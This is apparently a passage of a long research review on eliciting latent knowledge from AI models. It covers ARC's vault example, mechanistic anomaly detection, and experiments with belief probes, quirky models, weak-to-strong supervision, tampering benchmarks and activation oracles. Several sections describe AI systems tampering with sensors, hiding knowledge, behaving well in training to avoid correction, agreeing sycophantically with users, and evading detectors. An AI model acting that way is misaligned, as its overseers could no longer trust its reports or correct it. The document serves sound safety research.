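Christiano and colleagues also wanted to trace the causes of the reporter's answers. People expect that a diamond in the room at ten minutes will probably be there at eleven. Both reporters' answers fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because something in the predictor links the diamond's position at one time to its position at the next, and the translator exposes that link. The human simulator gives such answers because it searches for a story that would make sense of the video to a human.

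A "reason" for consistency here is roughly a way to verify it. The crudest way is to run the whole computation on many inputs and see whether the consistency holds. A more informative reason might be that one neuron stands for "diamond in the room at ten minutes", another stands for the same thing at eleven, and a large weight connects them. Christiano and colleagues say they have no good definition of a reason, but they suggest three ways to use one.

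Developers could train a reporter together with an explanation of why it is consistent, and prefer simple explanations. The translator's consistency should follow directly from local facts about the predictor. The simulator's explanation needs an extra step, because those facts explain patterns in the video, and the patterns then have to explain why inferences from the video agree. Developers could also prefer reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor over reporters that create it themselves. This second preference is closer to the original intuition but harder to define.

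The remaining suggestion treats the reason as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same world and that the reporter matches up their models correctly. By Bayes' rule, roughly:

odds of H after finding the reason = prior odds of H × P(reason | H) / P(reason | random reporter)

If the prior odds are a million to one against H, the reason must be more than a million times as likely if H is true as if H is false to make H probable. A human simulator's consistency gives little support, because its search would have found a consistent story whatever the predictor contained.

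### Detecting unusual mechanisms

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) shifts the focus from the reporter's answers to patterns in the predictor's forecasts. Mechanistic anomaly detection means looking for cases where a model produces its output in an unusual way, even if the input and output seem ordinary. Mark Xu, who worked on it at ARC, described the aim in an interview with Filan (2023) as checking that the same mechanisms are at work in new situations as in training.

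The builders start with trusted cases, in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe. In the predictor's forecasts for these cases, millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from matching angles, and it stays the same from frame to frame. The builders look for an explanation of this very specific pattern in the predictor's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They don't need to explain how training produced the weights, because training affects the output only through them. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras receive light from an arrangement of atoms that small disturbances don't change.

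When a new forecast shows a safe diamond, the builders check whether this explanation covers it. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the explanation doesn't cover the forecast, because the image stays the same only because the thief matched the fake to the original. This holds even if the replica is correct to the last atom, since the atoms went through an enormous disturbance designed to leave no trace. If a robber somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, ARC thinks one could plausibly say that the robber hadn't stolen it.

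A real predictor might have thousands of separate reasons for forecasting a safe-looking diamond, and nobody can say which of them amount to tampering. But the builders may know that tampering accounts for less than some small share, ε, of the safe-looking forecasts in training. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of those forecasts could then be the full set of reasons that don't involve tampering. The builders reject a new forecast if at least one such set fails to explain it.

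This is cautious, but it can mean rejecting cases in which the diamond is safe. In the vault example, the diamond looks safe in 92% of training cases, including the 2% in which a convincing fake is responsible. Fakes therefore account for 2.2% of the safe-looking pictures, and ε has to be larger than that. If a jammed door foiled a theft in 1% of those pictures, the builders would also have to reject every new case in which a jammed door saved the diamond.

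### Gliders

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the method with an example from the Game of Life. Some scientists can't see the grid, but they have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suppose that an object travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing that it consists of five live cells. They train a model to reproduce the readings, and the model happens to work by filling a grid at random and running the game's rules on it.

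One can explain the excess by following a sequence of events inside the model. The five cells of a glider appear by chance at a given place about 0.004% of the time. The cells ahead are probably empty, in which case the rules carry the glider across A and, 100 steps later, across B. This crude argument predicts a rate of 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate for coincidences and less than half the true rate. It also provides a test, in which a program checks, for each new pair of firings, whether the five cells appeared and whether anything got in their way.

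A fuller explanation would include rarer mechanisms, such as an acorn, a small pattern that grows and might set off both sensors. Suppose acorns explain 0.01% of the correlation between the sensors. If the scientists require an explanation to account for 99.9% of the correlation, they can leave acorns out, so a pair of firings caused by an acorn counts as possibly not a glider. ARC at first hoped the simplest explanation would leave out such cases by itself, but came to think it wouldn't always.

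ARC then applies the test to strawberries, treating a strawberry as the usual common cause of features such as the red colour, seeds and flavour.

| What is on the plate | Why it has a strawberry's properties | Strawberry? |
|---|---|---|
| An imitation from a laboratory | Someone copied the look and taste | No |
| An atom-by-atom replica | A machine copied the atoms | No |
| Fruit from a plant with a synthetic genome | Someone read the genes and rebuilt them | No |
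| A berry that a robot smashed and reconstructed | The repair restored them | No |
| A berry that a robot picked in a field | It grew with them and nothing disturbed it | Yes, ideally |

The post's author at first saw the replica's exclusion as a bug but later decided it was right. An AI asked for transport shouldn't kill the passenger and assemble a perfect copy at the destination.

### Good outcomes with unusual causes

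The last row includes the word "ideally" because robots may never have picked strawberries in training. The same difficulty arises in the game of life with glider guns, patterns that emit a stream of gliders. In the explanation from training, the glider first forms by chance, so the explanation doesn't cover a glider from a gun. In the vault, if nobody attempted a theft during training, a brilliant defence against a thief may look as abnormal as a screen over the lens. This test requires the whole chain of causes to be familiar, whereas the human simulator ignores everything before the picture.

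In a comment on the forum copy of Christiano's post (2022), a reader called Vaniver objected that in the typical important case, people want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. Christiano replied that a patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but needn't be healthy for the normal reason. So the AI could cure the patient with a new drug, but it shouldn't doctor the video.

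That answer requires us to stop tracing the chain at the patient's health, which brings back the distality problem of which cause in the chain to choose. ARC concedes that with one sensor the strategy can't distinguish between points on the causal path. With both a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, the strategy might pick out the latest cause that the two readings share, much as Davidson's triangulation picks out the table.

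An explanation would have to cover why the camera and plate agreed in training and, separately, why each gave the reading it did in the new case. The builders would reject the new case if any such explanation failed to explain why the two new readings agree. After a clever defence, both readings depend on the diamond's being safe, so whatever explains them also explains their agreement. After tampering, an explanation can include the robber's separate effects on the camera and the plate without treating tampering as a source of agreement, because tampering wasn't the source in training. ARC isn't sure what "correlation" means in a single case, and set the idea aside until it had a better account of explanation.

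### What counts as the same mechanism

Suppose a new case has some feature X that was rare in training, such as a particular cell being on. The argument that diamonds stay put splits into one for cases with X and one for cases without it. The second covers nearly all the training data but not the new case. Since every new case has some rare feature, a method that allows such splits will reject everything.

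ARC hopes to rule them out by the structure of the argument. If the reasoning never uses the absence of X, perhaps it should count as covering cases with X too. Alternatively, the builders could settle on one explanation and consider only its subsets. If that explanation never mentions X, it may have no subset that depends on X. Both ideas are reasonable, but they need a definition of an explanation's parts, which ARC doesn't have.

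So the method needs a prior choice about what counts as the same. The difficulty resembles the qua problem, because a quiet night in the vault is an example of a diamond staying put, and also of a diamond staying put while nobody owns a certain kind of drill. How often the alarm sounds depends on which description the method uses. Critics fear false alarms whenever a thief brings an unfamiliar drill, while the programme's supporters expect them only in more outlandish situations. Without an algorithm, neither side can show that it is right. Still, the builders would have to choose only once, for explanations in general and without mentioning diamonds, which would be easier to defend than a separate choice for each word.

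### Two mechanisms with one explanation

Even with a good definition, there may be no quick way to tell a normal mechanism from tampering. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. The test divides aⁿ by n, where a is a number smaller than n, and n passes if the remainder is a. Every prime passes whatever a is, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers.

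The smallest Carmichael number is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime n passes because its only prime factor is itself, and n − 1 divides n − 1. At one level, the explanation is the same for both, since one less than each prime factor divides one less than the number. At a finer level, the explanations differ, because this condition holds trivially for primes but by a run of coincidences for 561. Someone who searches for a number that passes and also has a property rare among primes may well find a Carmichael number, just as a search for plans that look good may find one that involves tampering.

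Better tests separate the two, but mathematicians had none until the 1970s, and the simple test gives no obvious hint of how to construct them. ARC's post reports no known case of clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient test can separate, but it gives only about a 20% chance that some general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If it fails, the problem extends well beyond anomaly detection, because rewarding honest answers and understanding how the predictor works are both useless when training can't find any efficient way to recognise tampering. The builders might then have to make the sensors harder to fool than the diamond is to guard, and would be relying on the balance of physical power between attacker and defender.

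An explanation can also be so coarse that it covers both mechanisms. "A competent AI is trying to make the cameras show a diamond" applies equally well whether the AI honestly defends the diamond or puts a screen over the lens. A method can't simply ban such explanations, because people rely on them constantly. For example, people expect a shop to have food because the staff know their jobs.

The same difficulty affects ARC's hope of catching a model that behaves well in training only to avoid correction. ARC expects the mechanism behind the model's answers to change, so that the answers vary with its beliefs about the world in training and with its strategy when it turns on people. A critic can reply that the model was doing whatever served its goal both times, so nothing unusual has happened.

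### Labels that all passed through belief

Every "yes" in training passed through a labeller's belief, so belief is part of the normal mechanism. That causes trouble for a rule that selects one variable, but it matters less here because the test also requires the earlier steps. When the thief puts up the screen, the steps from picture to belief and from belief to label are normal, but the step from diamond to picture is missing. Belief predicts labels better than the fact does, but this is irrelevant because the test does not depend on which variable is the best predictor.

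The builders have to start the explanation at the predictor's inputs and include how the predictor gets from them to the video. If they explain only how a reporter gets from the video to a "yes", the same explanation also covers a perfect fake. The version with two sensors needs the raw readings, because the latest common cause of several labels may be the footage that all the labellers watched.

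The builders also can't work out from the labels how large ε should be, because a fake that fooled the labeller appears in the training set as a normal "yes". They need another reason to believe that such cases are rare, such as knowing that the AI in charge of the vault was too weak to produce them.

### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three tasks: defining explanations, finding them for important behaviour, and checking whether a particular instance of the behaviour is "because of" a given explanation. The second task looked riskiest, because there was no simple reason to think it was feasible. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how ARC turned to the more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs. For simple networks with random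 weights, ARC now has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does.

Checking individual cases has meanwhile become a lower priority at ARC. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda, "mostly on the back burner". He thinks it would cure both deception and the gaming of rewards if it worked. But nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he can't say how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Tests on existing models have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) found no detector that was effective across all the models and tasks it tested.

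Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, to which he gives less than even odds. Developers would need the second to hold in order to explain a network while training it. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He still believes that explanations would let developers define training objectives by the causes of what they observe, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck.

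## What experiments on language models show

Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and much of that text is about people who are mistaken. A good language model, like the predictor in the vault, can therefore use both the facts and people's beliefs to make its predictions. Researchers can look for both in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer to one question from those numbers. A probe is a very simple reporter, so it can fail in the same way, by learning what somebody would say instead of what is true.

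### Characters who are mistaken

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave short stories to two models of about seven billion parameters, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains, then trained some probes to predict whether the statement was true in the story and others to predict whether Noor would think it was. Each probe read a single attention head, a part of the model that carries information from one word to another.

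Many of Mistral-7B's attention heads indicated whether the statement was true. Most carried no information about Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers predicted it with more than 80% accuracy.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether models use what the probe finds, Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations towards the pattern they had found for a character who believes something false, then asked the model what the character believed. On stories with a mistaken character, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 33% to 66%, while a push in a random direction changed nothing. Its accuracy on informed characters fell from 95% to 85%. DeepSeek-7B improved from 47% to 74% on mistaken characters, but the share of stories it got right in both the mistaken and informed versions rose only from 37% to 38%, because the push mostly replaced errors about mistaken characters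 with errors about informed ones.

Later work has found similar representations in other models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Bortoletto and colleagues tested several model families and found that representations of belief are more reliable in larger models and after training to follow instructions. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) probed LLaVA-Next-Video, which takes video as input, as the vault's predictor does. Many of its attention heads captured what the main character believed. *Mechanist* (2026) identified distinct "belief heads" in the Pythia family of models and reproduced the finding in another family, OLMo. In Pythia-1B, these heads formed during training at about the same time as the abilities they support.

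Such studies show that models can keep a character's information apart from the reader's, but they don't test for a fact that no reader could know, which matters for the vault. In a story, whatever the narrator says is true, and an attentive reader believes the narrator. What is true in the story therefore always agrees with what a well-informed reader would believe, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other.

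### How a question selects belief or fact

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where language models internally separate what someone believes from what is true. They used very simple texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue, but in reality it is red," and asked either what color Anna thinks the cup is or what color it really is. In models from three families, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2, they copied a small part of the model's internal state from one text into another and checked whether the answer changed.

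Steele and colleagues found one mechanism that holds the colour and another that selects which colour the model reports. The part of the state that controls the answer about Anna's belief also controls the answer about reality, with 87% to 95% of its full effect. They call this part a value slot, which holds a colour but doesn't indicate whether the colour is believed or real.

The model selects between Anna's belief and the fact at the end of the question, in what the paper calls a router. Copying in a router from a text about a different object in a different colour switched the answer between the colour Anna believed and the true colour in every test, and never to the colour in the other text. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced correct answers about the cup's true colour from 100%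 to 2%. Removing the router for the other kind of question had almost no effect.

This complicates causal-explanatory reference-fixing, which treats fact and belief as two variables and picks one. In these models, a search that examined only the value slot would find no difference between fact and belief, because the difference depends on how the model processes the question. The earlier text still carries some of this information. In one version of Qwen2.5, a probe on the colour word distinguished perfectly between words from the sentence about belief and words from the sentence about reality.

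Two other results are relevant to the vault. When the question mentioned neither Anna nor reality, the models gave the true colour in 75% to 100% of cases, which is an encouraging default for a reporter. When the text didn't state Anna's belief, the models inferred it from what she had seen. Changing which of two painters a character saw changed the reported belief in about 99% of cases. A human simulator also has to compute this step from picture to belief in the label chain.

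The effect of removing the routers shows that the models use them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for calling a representation a belief: use, accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Steele and colleagues' short texts about coloured cups hardly test the last three. The texts also state the true colour outright, whereas the vault's predictor gets no text stating where the diamond is.

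### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Studies of stories ask whether a model represents both fact and belief. They don't establish which of the two a reporter will learn from labels. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, designed an experiment for this. They took eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, and trained each further on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. This gave them 96 "quirky" models. Each one answered correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and made systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules:

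| Question | When Bob answers "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | When its first digit is one too high |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | When it is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | When it lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this review positive? | When it contains a word from a list of positive words |

Mistakes like these resemble the fakes in the vault more than slips of the finger, because anyone who knows the rule can predict them.

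Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice's name. In those cases the correct answer and the model's answer agree, so a probe could learn to track either one. Flawless labels likewise fit both the direct translator and the human simulator. The researchers then tested the probes on the hardest quarter of the questions, with Bob's name in the prompt, where the model's answers were often wrong.

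Each probe's score, called AUROC, is how often it ranked a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The score doesn't depend on where one draws the line between "yes" and "no". The best probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions and 0.53 for one trained on Bob's answers. The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

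In this experiment, probes on the middle layers followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as it could on the training questions. These results give some support to penalising dependence on late variables, although their rule for choosing the layer was itself based partly on these experiments.

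The result also depended on correct labels. In a reverse test, probes trained on Bob's answers, using prompts with Bob's name, did not switch to the model's correct answers when Alice's name appeared. Leaving out labels did not solve the problem either. Two methods that look for a consistent difference between a statement and its negation recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones.

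The results show that a model trained to give wrong answers can keep the right ones in a form that a simple probe can read. But the models had learned the facts before they learned Bob's rules, and the extra training changed them only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues let the extra training adjust every weight, the best method recovered 69% of the gap instead of 76% on the same models. It is also unclear whether such a model is hiding what it believes or just playing Bob. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

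People can answer the questions in the test. Mallen and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable, because they could not score the probes without known answers. The hard questions therefore stand in for questions that no person can check.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested what happens when labels contain many systematic errors. In place of a human labeller, they used a small model, the supervisor. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The student could learn the task or learn to predict the labels its supervisor would give, including the wrong ones.

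The team measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the larger model would reach 90% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, students at the level of GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when models at the level of GPT-2 supervised them. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. The students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where they usually recovered about 10%.

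Students copied some of their supervisors' errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they share mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 78% of the time, they must make the same mistake in at least 8% of cases. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen all the labels once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

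Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained on unlimited labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly. This agrees with the vault calculation, in which each additional label increases the belief variable's expected lead over the fact.

Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, whereas Yudkowsky had expected more capable AI systems to shift towards the teacher's psychology. A large model may have no existing representation of a small model's mistakes, and a limited set of labels may not be enough to build one. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be different, because future models will probably have good representations of human behaviour. Under the complexity penalty, a small model's mistakes may take many bits to describe, whereas a model trained on human writing already contains most of a description of people, so human errors may take few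 additional bits. The experiment therefore probably understates how hard imitation will be to avoid when people give the labels.

The team also rewarded students for being confident in their own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method relies on the student's confident answers being true. If a model were most confident in what people usually say, the same reward would reinforce that instead.

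Researchers still disagree about why students outperform their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups. The student may have greater capacity, its training may restrict it more or in a different way, or its training may stop before it has absorbed all the supervisor's errors. The paper studies a simple mathematical case in which the student has none of these advantages, and examines another factor, the number of examples the supervisor labels. Until researchers know which explanation applies to large language models, it will be hard to predict whether the effect would persist if humans replaced small models as supervisors.

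### Probes that follow an opinion

The experiments on quirky models and weak-to-strong generalisation used models far behind those of 2026. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) test whether the same hopes hold on less convenient data. They took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. In each pair they picked a solution at random and added a character who agreed with it, so the character's opinion was no guide to the truth.

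Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and tried many ways of getting it to identify the correct solution. Some methods used no labels, and others trained a probe on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character's opinion was present. For most methods, changes to punctuation lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, and changes to tense by at most 2. The researchers think this is because the opinion stands out more in the model's internal state than the other features do.

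Tests on real political statements, labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, gave a similar result. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every method gave answers that matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. Combining many probes, or labelled easy cases with unlabelled hard ones, helped only partly.

In these failures, the probes followed the character's opinion because it was easy to find. Unlike in the vault calculation, no wrong label rewarded them for this. Even perfect labels on easy cases may therefore not be enough to make a probe track the truth. However, the study used models that had not been trained as assistants, and it did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods.

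A concept can also be too hard to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a label-free method that searches for answers that are mutually consistent according to a model. The researchers tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. As they expected, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected good poetry with the sun. It would have the same problem with any fact that a model represents but doesn't readily associate with the question.

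*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses the opinion of the model's user instead of an invented character like Bob. The researchers first ask a model a science question with no hint. A user then suggests a different answer, and the researchers collect the cases in which the model switches to the user's answer. This is closer to ordinary use, since chatbots often agree with their users. But the design counts the model's first answer as its true belief, which assumes that the model is honest when nobody has expressed an opinion.

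*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that probes on a reasoning model's activations can also estimate how strongly the model is leaning towards a user's wrong answer at each step. In one model, Falcon-H1R, a simple analysis of the words it had written detected this agreement better than the probes did. In such cases, people could detect the agreement by reading the model's text.

### When every sensor agrees

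An alternative to asking for the truth directly is to detect when something has interfered with the evidence. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four sets of cases for this, including a version of the vault written in Python. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber then each run some code. Three measurements are then taken: the greatest shine of the contents, their greatest hardness, and the vault's printed description. If the protector adds a rock as hard as the diamond and alters the code that reports the shine and the description, and the robber then removes the diamond, all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

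A detector has to distinguish these false alarms of success from cases in which the diamond really is safe. Its developers have 5,000 trusted examples without tampering. They also have 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% contain successful tampering, but they don't know which. The other three sets have the same structure:

| What the detector must judge | Measurements | Model | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
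| Is the diamond in the vault? | Shine, hardness, description | Codegen, 350 million parameters | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Will an AI in a story really earn its profit target? | An auditor's three checks | Pythia, 1.4 billion | Three techniques beat the baselines but are far from perfect |
| Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of an edited version | MPT, 7 billion | Two techniques beat the baselines but remain well below the ceiling |
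| Is a computer program correct? | Its test results | Codegen, 2 billion | No technique beats the baselines |

Roger and colleagues compare the vault techniques with a probe trained on the correct answers, which serves as the ceiling on performance. They report a large remaining gap in their results section but describe the performance as almost equal in their discussion.

One of the more successful techniques detects failed tampering. If two sensors report a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such cases, then applied it where all the sensors agreed. The technique requires several sensors, and some attempts at tampering must fail. The datasets about texts and programs contain no strong traces of failed tampering, which may explain the technique's poor results there, though the researchers aren't sure.

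Another technique applies more directly to the label chain. It removes from the activations the direction that best separates cases where all the measurements are positive from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted examples, in the hope that what is left tracks whether the diamond is there. On the vault task, this did better than the search for failed tampering when fakes were common relative to real successes.

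The vault results show that a model trained to predict sensors can contain usable information about the fact behind them, even when the sensors agree and are wrong. But people wrote the examples of tampering in advance, from templates. Nobody trained an AI to find tampering that the detector would miss, though the search over plans in the SmartVault might find such tampering.

Mallen and colleagues also used their quirky models to test anomaly detection. Their detector learned the normal pattern of probe readings across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The best versions scored 0.95 on average, where 0.5 is guessing, and most were nearly perfect on tasks where the two names led to clearly different behaviour.

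That figure may overstate performance, because the prompts also differ in the name. On three tasks where Alice and Bob behaved much alike, one of the best versions still scored between 0.75 and 0.90, so it may have been reacting partly to the name "Bob" rather than to the errors. Johnston and colleagues' mixed results from 2025 are another reason for caution.

Canavan and colleagues tried a related task, detecting malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sets in which 99% or all of the examples were safe. Only the probe trained on comparisons of numbers, and on none of the commands, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but 0.67 on the smaller version. It is remarkable that a probe trained on such simple examples of truth works on malicious code at all, but the difference between the models makes the probe hard to rely on.

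### Asking a second model

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers any question about them in ordinary language, whereas a probe answers only one question. This makes the oracle the closest existing thing to ARC's reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such oracles on about a million examples. These were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

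They then tested the oracles on models that withhold information. In a game of Taboo, a model outputs hints about a secret word but never the word itself. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had built such models and recovered the word both by prompting and by examining activations. On a later set of 20 Taboo models, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another model, which secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best prompting method on two of three such tests.

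An oracle can score well by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as any reader of that text would, without learning anything about what the model is withholding. Researchers call this text inversion, and it is very close to what a human simulator does with the vault's video. One of Karvonen and colleagues' tests guards against it. They trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For three models with public weights, the oracle correctly named details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time.

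The oracle was therefore using information that wasn't in the text. But when asked directly, the models with public weights could answer the same questions more than 80% of the time, so most of the information they held didn't reach the oracle's answers. Karvonen and colleagues add that the models' ability to answer was fragile, since they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to address two common complaints about oracles, that they invent details and give vague answers. They wrote new training questions about what a model would go on to write, choosing ones that were hard to answer from the text so far. Together with other changes, these questions raised the overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The oracles still often invented details. On the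 Taboo task, a single answer was right 47% of the time. When the researchers took ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, 94% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19% of cases had one.

An oracle that usually gives no answer but is rarely wrong when it does might be very useful to the vault's owner. But checking whether ten answers from one oracle agree can't reveal a mistake that the oracle makes every time, and its training could produce such mistakes. Some of the yes-or-no questions asked whether a statement was true, and the oracle was trained on labels that people could supply. In the Taboo tests, the experimenters chose an ordinary word as the secret. Success there shows that an oracle can report something a model was trained to hide, but not that it can report something the people who made its labels would have got wrong.
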